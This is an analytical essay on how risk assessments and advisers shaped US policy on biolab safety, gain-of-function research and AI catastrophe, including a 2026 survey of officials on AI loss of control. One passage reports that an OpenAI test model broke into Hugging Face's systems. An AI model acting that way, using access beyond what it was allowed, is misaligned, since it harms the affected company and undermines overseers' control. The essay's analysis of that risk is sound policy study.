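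### Kansas: from 70 percent to 0.11 percent

In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, for a laboratory to replace the one on Plum Island, off Long Island. By 2012 it was expected to cost $1.14 billion, according to the public radio station KCUR (2012). The laboratory would study foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely endangers people but spreads very quickly among cattle, and Kansas has millions of them. Congress ordered a risk assessment of the site and a review by the National Research Council, and barred the department from committing construction money until the review was complete.

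The 2010 assessment found that the virus was especially likely to escape on contaminated objects or with workers who had not worn respirators. Its data and methods implied a 70 percent chance of an outbreak over the laboratory's 50-year life. The reviewers thought the assessment still underestimated the risk, so Congress ordered a revision and froze the money again. In 2012, the department and its contractors revised the figure to 0.11 percent. The comparison below uses numbers from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012).

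| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | An outbreak, by the two riskiest routes | An accidental release, from any of 142 events |
| Chance over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely causes | Contaminated objects, unprotected workers | Earthquakes, tornadoes |

The first yearly figure, about 2.4 percent, is the value of p that solves 1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.7. The estimated yearly chance fell by a factor of about 1,100. The drop would be even larger if both figures covered the same events, because the 2012 figure covers more events and includes releases that would not start an outbreak.

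Nearly all of the fall came from a lower estimate of the risk from accidents in daily operations. The contractors now considered natural disasters about 20 times as likely as daily operations to cause a release. That put the chance of a release from daily operations at roughly one in a million per year, the same figure experts had given for reactor accidents in the 1950s.

The committee accepted that more complete building plans might explain some of the drop, but found that much of the rest came from optimistic assumptions, particularly about human error. For at least one route, the contractors assumed, with little justification, that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere. They also underestimated how much infectious material could escape.

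The contractors also treated failures as independent and so overlooked common causes, which the Lewis panel had worried about with reactors. When analysts multiply estimates that are too low, the errors compound. If a release requires three failures and each estimate is ten times too low, a true risk of one in 1,000 comes out as one in a million.

Other errors overstated the risk. The contractors had used a measure of ground shaking that suits tall buildings better than low ones, which may have made a damaging earthquake look 20 times too likely. They had also ignored how well the building would withstand earthquakes and tornadoes. Correcting these mistakes would shrink the largest part of the total, while correcting the error rates would increase a much smaller part. The committee did not calculate its own total. It called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects", but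 thought the building plans looked sound. Neither version of the assessment considered terrorism or other malicious acts.

The freeze on construction money would end once the reviewers finished their work, whatever they concluded. On the day the review came out, Kansas's two senators and its governor issued a joint statement urging construction (Agri-Pulse, 2012). The government built the laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, and opened it in 2023. The two reviews delayed construction and led to a better, though still faulty, analysis, but they did not determine whether or where the laboratory was built.

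### Gryphon's study of gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people involves experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous. It became a public issue in 2011 because researchers in two NIH-funded projects had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. A series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 revived the debate, although none involved such experiments.

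On October 17, 2014, the government paused funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible through the air in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The government asked for recommendations from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel of mostly academic scientists.

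NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that would test Anthropic's models eight years later, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the contract was worth $1.1 million and that Gryphon's report ran to 1,001 pages. The contract was worth more than four times the State Department's award to Gladstone. NIH awarded it in March 2015, two months before the board approved its framework for conducting the study, but still used the framework to supervise the work.

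To assess the risk of accidents, Rocco Casagrande's team at Gryphon Scientific estimated the chance that someone becomes infected, the chance that the infection escapes local control, and the damage a global outbreak would then do. The team mostly compared a modified virus with a natural one. If accidents are equally common with both, the unknown accident rate cancels out of the ratio of their risks, so the comparison needs less data than an absolute estimate.

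The drawback of a ratio is that it depends heavily on the virus chosen for comparison. If work with a natural virus has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, a modified version five times as risky adds 4,000, but if the natural virus's expected toll is one death, a version 100 times as risky adds only 99. For pandemic influenza, Gryphon's summary used the 1918 virus, which killed tens of millions of people, so even a very dangerous modification could look like a modest increase. The full report let readers choose other strains.

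Gryphon's most alarming finding was that a modified influenza strain that spread like a pandemic virus and killed at least 5 percent of the people who caught it would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain then known. Making bird flu or a coronavirus more transmissible could also raise the risk significantly, because the natural strains known at the time did not spread well enough among people to cause a global outbreak. Resistance to antiviral drugs mattered less, since it would make an outbreak worse only in rich countries that had stockpiled the drugs.

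Gryphon also concluded that theft and other deliberate acts deserved as much attention as accidents, partly because a covert infection is more likely to start an outbreak. It saw little extra danger in publishing more influenza research, since the methods were already public, but significant danger in publishing coronavirus research. It found that gain-of-function methods were essential for producing enough effective seasonal flu vaccine, but that some other research had safer alternatives.

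### What the reviewers found missing

The board heard from critics on both sides at its January 2016 meeting, according to the minutes (NSABB 2016). Tom Inglesby of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center objected that the 1918 virus was not a suitable standard for acceptable risk, and that the account of benefits mostly reflected the opinions of people who favored the research. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 projects, thought Gryphon had made the work look too dangerous. He said that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses, and that the analysis ignored the extra protections in laboratories like his.

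David Relman of Stanford asked whether Gryphon had spoken to researchers who avoided gain-of-function methods. Corey Meyer of Gryphon answered that all the interviewees used both gain-of-function and alternative methods, and that few researchers who relied only on alternatives had responded well to requests. This is a serious gap, because those researchers would know best whether the alternatives were good enough. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) reports that Gryphon interviewed 86 people in all.

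Casagrande conceded that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the study and said nobody should base policy on them. Most laboratory accidents come from human error, and the true rate was unknown. The outside reviewers also had little time. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Klotz (2015) explained that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he limited himself to the chapter on accidents.

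### From Selgelid's ethics paper to the board's rules

Gryphon could estimate how much an experiment might increase the danger, but not how much danger was acceptable. NIH commissioned a separate paper on that question from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, he proposed eight principles for judging a project. Most were matters of degree. For instance, a study could justify more risk if the question it would answer was more important. Others concerned fairness between countries, democratic decision-making, and whether a less risky study would be equally useful.

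The board turned this kind of reasoning into a list of eight conditions for funding. These included that no safer method could answer the question equally well and that the new pathogen could arise naturally. Officials can apply conditions more easily than a sliding scale, but the list made the hardest judgment, whether the benefits to society justified the risks, easy to overlook by including it as a single item.

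The January criticism also seems to have changed the board's definition. Its draft had covered only pathogens that were highly transmissible, highly virulent and likely to resist control measures. Relman argued that the last requirement was irrelevant. In the final version, adopted in May, the board dropped it as a separate test and asked instead whether the pathogen could spread uncontrollably. The board also added a finding that some studies should not go ahead. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), Gryphon's Casagrande said from the floor that the draft did not quite fit his team's findings on viruses that evade immunity.

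### An agency that paid for its own assessment

NIH funded the disputed research and paid for both Gryphon's study and Selgelid's paper. The National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) acknowledged that NIH and two foundations had also helped pay for the Academies' public symposium on the subject in March 2016. Relman complained of an inherent conflict of interest at institutions that fund and conduct such work. Kenneth Berns, a board member, accepted that NIH had a vested interest in continuing the research and asked who else could have the final say.

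Gerald Epstein of the White House science office, who was coordinating the new policy, described Gryphon as an independent contractor. The board had set the framework, its members were subject to federal ethics rules, and the White House would lead the policy process. Casagrande said Gryphon had tried to interview researchers on both sides.

Gryphon's findings partly support this. A firm trying to please NIH is unlikely to have stressed that some modified strains would be more dangerous than anything in nature. The section on benefits is less reassuring because it relied so heavily on people who did the research. The procurement rules on conflicts of interest would not have helped much, since they cover the contractor's interests and this interest was NIH's. Another agency could have paid for the study and chosen the contractor.

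### The rules of 2017

The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, turned it into a working procedure that December. NIH then lifted the pause after just over three years. It could again fund the riskiest experiments, but only after an HHS panel had weighed their risks and benefits (Reason, 2025).

In 2016 the board had recommended a department-level panel, and the HHS criteria closely followed the board's eight conditions. This is good evidence that officials used its advice directly. Gryphon's influence was more conceptual. The board said Gryphon's study had helped it understand which experiments were of concern, and the study narrowed the debate from "gain-of-function research" in general to a small part of it. The whole process also delayed the decision, as the government had openly intended.

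Officials did not adopt the board's recommendation to cover privately funded work. NIH, which had a vested interest, also still decided which research proposals to refer to the HHS panel.

### The ban of 2026

The Covid-19 pandemic made the issue far more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. That September, a Senate committee approved a bill that would have given an independent panel the power to fund such research in place of NIH, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Carrie Wolinetz, who had run NIH's science policy office during the pause, had told senators in written testimony for a hearing that July that the system "may be imperfect" but rested on decades of experience (Wolinetz 2024).

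In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told the White House science office to write a new policy. NIH began terminating and suspending projects while the old policies formally remained in force, as Kuiken (2025) explained in a report for Congress. The replacement policy came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. The board's 2016 definition required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The new policy requires only one of the seven outcomes, and it also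 covers animal and plant diseases. It exempts purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, unless certain foreign parties are involved, but the ban can apply once scientists propose to make a pathogen they have designed.

Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules found the wording vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, thought the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The policy's text supports his concern, since it prohibits dangerous research but says in a footnote that officials should weigh the possible benefits for new medicines. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gryphon had studied only influenza and coronaviruses, so its work gives little guidance on whether those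 suspensions made sense.

The benefits also remain in dispute. GAO found no broad agreement on how far this research had directly led to vaccines and treatments, although there was broad consensus that it could be dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

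The policy cites no risk assessment, by Gryphon or anyone else. A commissioned study helped set the terms of the 2017 rules, but the 2026 ban came from a presidential order. The government responded to the old complaint about NIH judging its own research. Borderline projects must now go to an "independent third-party review body", whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous. But the funding agencies set up this body, and its members can include government officials. It only makes recommendations, and the agency that wants to fund an experiment still makes the final decision.

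## What US officials believe about AI catastrophe and where the belief came from

Most of the advisers in these cases hoped to change how officials think, but until recently hardly anyone had asked officials what they thought. The fullest attempt so far is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published in September 2026 with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It surveyed 111 people who work or used to work in national security. Most thought there was a real chance of losing control of AI, but few expected this to end in extinction. Federal agencies themselves say much less about either risk.

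### Who answered the survey

IST sent out 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews and the rest online. IST offered each participant $150. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries.

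They were also unusually interested in AI. Ninety-three percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The survey is therefore decent evidence about officials who handle AI but not about the average diplomat or colonel.

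The people who didn't respond could also have changed the main result a lot. The 87 percent figure represents about 97 of the 111 respondents. If everyone else among the 350 people IST invited had rated the danger as low, the figure would have been about 28 percent. That is an extreme assumption, but people who find the subject silly are less likely to spend 40 minutes responding.

### What the 87 percent believed

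The 87 percent are those who saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, so respondents were far from a consensus. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release, adds that in this scenario people would have no way to regain control.

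The press release also states that 33 percent of respondents "expected" this to happen, but 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. At the launch event, the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), but a median estimate of one in three does not support that description.

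Respondents were much less worried about mass death. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, commonly between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

These answers are consistent only if many respondents thought a loss of control would usually not cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 33 percent and the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent must believe that a loss of control would have at most about a 15 percent chance (0.05 / 0.33) of killing 10 million people by 2050. Some written comments describe people slowly losing oversight as they hand over tasks and forget how to do them. When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and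 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI.

IST's headline finding was that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers on both the risk and the acceptable level. Only 45 percent rated the risk above their acceptable level, and the other 16 percent chose the same range for both. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the sample size of 56 in their results, but the press release omits it and attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts".

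The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, had organized the 2015 open letter that the Pentagon cited to JASON. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. That same month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) listed "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the survey's subjects. The sponsor's main concern was thus on the agenda about three months before IST began writing the questions. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and it did publish results that don't help the sponsor's case, such as the low figures for extinction.

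The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, found similar pessimism in a survey of foreign policy experts, almost all of whom thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, July 2026).

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier survey of this community, so nobody can measure how far its views have moved. The best available comparison, a rough one, is that the White House thought in 2016 that general AI was at least decades away, while the median respondent in 2026 expected it by 2032.

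### Three years of threat assessments

The intelligence agencies list dangers to the country in their Annual Threat Assessment. Because its form is similar each year, it is a better record of change than the survey, although it includes only what the agencies are willing to say publicly. The comparison below draws mostly on Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

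| Assessment | How AI appears | Treatment of disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A technology "moving into its industrial age", which might help create new chemical weapons and help governments repress critics | Prominent, especially at the Senate hearing |
| 2025 | Mainly a contest with China, which wants to lead in AI by 2030, and a tool for Russia on the battlefield | Mentions Russian deepfakes but not their purpose or effects |
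| 2026 | A "defining technology for the 21st century", already used to choose targets in war, with a warning about autonomy | Almost absent |

Dawn reported that in 2025 AI was one item on a list of Chinese threats that also included conventional weapons, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites. By 2026 AI was much more prominent. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes an assessment in three parts, one of which covers technological challenges, meaning AI and quantum computing.

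The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, went a little further when she presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said humans had to remain in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This comes close to describing loss of control, but she did not explain it and then turned to weapons design and targeting, so she may have meant autonomous weapons. She said she was giving the agencies' assessment, not her own opinion.

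Gabbard told the senators that the assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so these changes do not simply show analysts changing their minds. Those priorities can greatly affect what the assessment covers. Disinformation nearly disappeared from it even though AI-generated propaganda had become more common, and the administration had dismantled government efforts against such propaganda.

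### Does magnifying old threats rule out a catastrophe?

The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the intelligence agencies have a more sensible view of AI than almost anyone else. He argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026) that they see AI as magnifying existing threats. He found three passages on AI's dangers in the 2026 assessment, none of which mentions extinction or superintelligence. Two say that people must keep control of AI or manage the risks of its autonomy, and the third says that AI and quantum computing will have a significant impact on national security.

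Klippenstein also cites two documents from 2024. In its own threat assessment, the Department of Homeland Security listed disinformation, cybercrime, radicalization, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and attacks on AI systems themselves. He points out that nearly all of these problems are older than AI. RAND wrote in its assessment for the department that AI adds "entropy and chaos" to problems people already have.

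His description of the documents is largely fair. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, spoke in the same terms at the March 2024 threat hearing. CyberScoop reported him as saying that if Chinese hackers stole American AI models, the term "force multiplier" would "sound like an understatement".

But the agencies' silence about extinction is weak evidence that they have considered the idea and rejected it. The assessment covers threats over the coming year, and the agencies mostly watch foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. An accident at an American AI company in the 2030s would fall outside its scope even if every analyst worried about it. The Homeland Security list was also two years old when Klippenstein cited it, and the RAND study was not official policy.

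The argument is also incomplete, because anything that made an existing threat such as nuclear war or a pandemic much more likely would be a catastrophic risk, even without a machine uprising. The documents do support the narrower claim that the agencies have not publicly endorsed the idea of AI destroying humanity on its own. The State Department stressed that Gladstone's warning was not the government's view.

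The Pentagon's position is further from the views of the survey's respondents. Its January 2026 AI strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note. The respondents leaned slightly toward caution on balancing speed and safety, though nearly half of those with government experience had served in that department. The difference may arise because political appointees write the strategy, and people can carry out a policy they privately disagree with.

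### What officials say persuaded them

Few officials have publicly explained how they came to their views on AI. None of the survey's 58 findings is about where respondents got their views, although several respondents said they had shortened their forecasts in recent months because AI was improving so quickly.

The best-known account of a president's views on AI comes from Bruce Reed, who was President Biden's deputy chief of staff. Reed told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself, heard cloned voices, and, at Camp David, watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Reed said, partly joking, that if Biden had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden's science advisers and several company executives had also discussed AI with him, but Reed explained the president's concern by citing the demonstrations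 and the film rather than a study.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, wrote in the New York Times in January 2023 that AI freaked him out. ChatGPT had been public for two months, and Gladstone had barely started its report for the State Department.

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about AI and had read the paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems may escape human control within a few years. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with colleagues at a small nonprofit, and no government agency commissioned it. Vance did not say it had changed his mind, and he doubted that the United States could pause if China kept going.

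These accounts are few and unrepresentative, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. But if commissioned reports had been the main source of these beliefs, someone would probably have mentioned one.

### Company executives and their critics

AI companies have had many chances to shape officials' views. Anthropic's chief executive warned the Senate about biological weapons in 2023, and the company's paid tester briefed the White House. The survey respondents thought officials commonly depended on industry in this way. One described a "dependence on industry voices" with no independent capacity for evaluation, and others feared that companies would use officials' ignorance to shape policy for profit. Cybersecurity Dive's *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (2026) summarized these concerns as a fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to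 control its regulators.

Some critics say that companies invented the fear of extinction to keep out competitors. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favor them. Klippenstein replies that LeCun had his own interest in opposing such rules, because licensing would most burden companies that give their models away, as Meta did.

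The complaints about dependence show that companies can influence officials, but not whether that influence makes officials more or less worried about catastrophe. Executives also promise enormous benefits, and some respondents dismissed AGI as a marketing term. Matheny published on human extinction in 2007, eight years before OpenAI existed, so companies did not originate the worry. But they probably helped make it respectable, because a warning from the person who sells the product is hard to dismiss as ignorance.

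### Advocates in the Capitol

The Future of Life Institute also reached officials more directly than through its survey. On September 18, 2025, it and the Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people to the US Capitol for a meeting on AGI. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists Lieu, Representative Bill Foster and experts from RAND among the participants. They discussed loss of control and steps the government could take that would be useful no matter how soon AGI arrived, such as building its own capacity to test models. IST announced the survey less than four weeks later.

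The same donor helped inform policymakers about loss of control and then paid for a survey of what people like them thought about it. This is not improper, but it makes the survey a poor test of whether advocacy works. Some respondents may have attended the meeting or others like it, and the published answers are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which ones did.

It is hard to tell how much such meetings shape officials' views, because people who sign up for a briefing on AI risk may do so because they are already concerned. Lieu had been alarmed for more than two years before he attended. Similarly, an agency may order a report on AI risk because its officials are already concerned.

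### ChatGPT, Mythos and the summer of 2026

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 let officials try a capable model for themselves, and most of the congressional hearings, forums and draft bills on advanced AI came afterward. But the release can't fully explain officials' concern about AI catastrophe, because the State Department bureau had already asked for a study of misalignment in October.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and that decision probably had a more specific effect. The survey opened just after the announcement, so respondents answered with the news in mind. Trump signed his order on testing models about two months later, and its classified tests cover only hacking. If the order had mainly followed the outside advisers, the tests would presumably also have covered biological weapons, which Gladstone, Gryphon and several RAND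 authors had emphasized.

Officials' clearest reaction to an event came that summer. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Thirteen days later the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Both groups named the incident as their reason. RAND's catastrophe study, by contrast, took almost two years to go from an act of Congress to publication.

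The survey closed six days before the disclosure, so its high figures for loss of control do not reflect it. Respondents already had the idea, and advisers and advocates are partly responsible for that. Years of warnings may also have led officials to see the break-in as an early case of AI escaping control rather than just another software fault. That would be conceptual use of the advice, but no one has tested whether it happened.

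Officials' beliefs don't fit well with the theory that commissioned advice drove them. The two best-known government-commissioned reviews of general AI, one by JASON and the other by RAND's center for Homeland Security, both played down the risk of loss of control. The RAND review found no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years. Two years later, the median respondent put the chance of it happening within ten years at one in three. Gladstone's report was closer to the respondents' view, though it proposed more extreme remedies.

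The survey found a similar pattern for biological weapons. About 70 percent of the 25 or so weapons specialists who answered that part expected AI to meaningfully raise the risk within three years. Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University, who advised on the survey, said at the launch event that there was more agreement among these specialists than among the biologists and model builders she talks to. So the specialists did not simply copy the views of the people closest to the laboratory work.

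### Why a match proves so little

In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The survey found 96 percent support for almost the same rule, but IST didn't publish the results until September, so the committee can't have taken the idea from them. The two match because human control of nuclear decisions was already widely accepted policy.

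Timing can also suggest influence where there may be none. Wray warned senators about stolen AI models on March 11, 2024, the day Gladstone published a report with the same warning. But the week before, the authorities had arrested a former Google engineer accused of taking AI secrets, which is a much simpler explanation for Wray's warning.

How much a match should count depends on how likely it was without the report. In terms of odds:

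odds of influence after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of the match if the report had influence ÷ chance of the match if it had none)

If a report and a rule share an idea that was already in circulation, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations, the match is poor evidence that the report influenced the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of influence is 20 percent before we compare the two. If a popular idea had a 60 percent chance of appearing in both with influence and a 50 percent chance without it, the match raises the probability of influence only to 23 percent. For an odd detail found nowhere else, those chances might be 30 percent and 1 percent, and a match would raise the probability to 88 percent.

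Even when an adviser's work and a government rule share an unusual detail, the match doesn't show who influenced whom. The adviser may have seen an early draft of the rule, or the adviser and the official may have taken the detail from the same colleague. Dated drafts and emails can settle this, but in most of these cases the government and its advisers have not released them.

Another survey could reveal more than this one did, though it couldn't replace those records. Tkeshelashvili said the results could serve as a baseline. If IST asked the same people the same questions again, it could see whether their estimates rose after the break-ins of summer 2026. It could also ask which reports they had read, and when, before asking what they believed.
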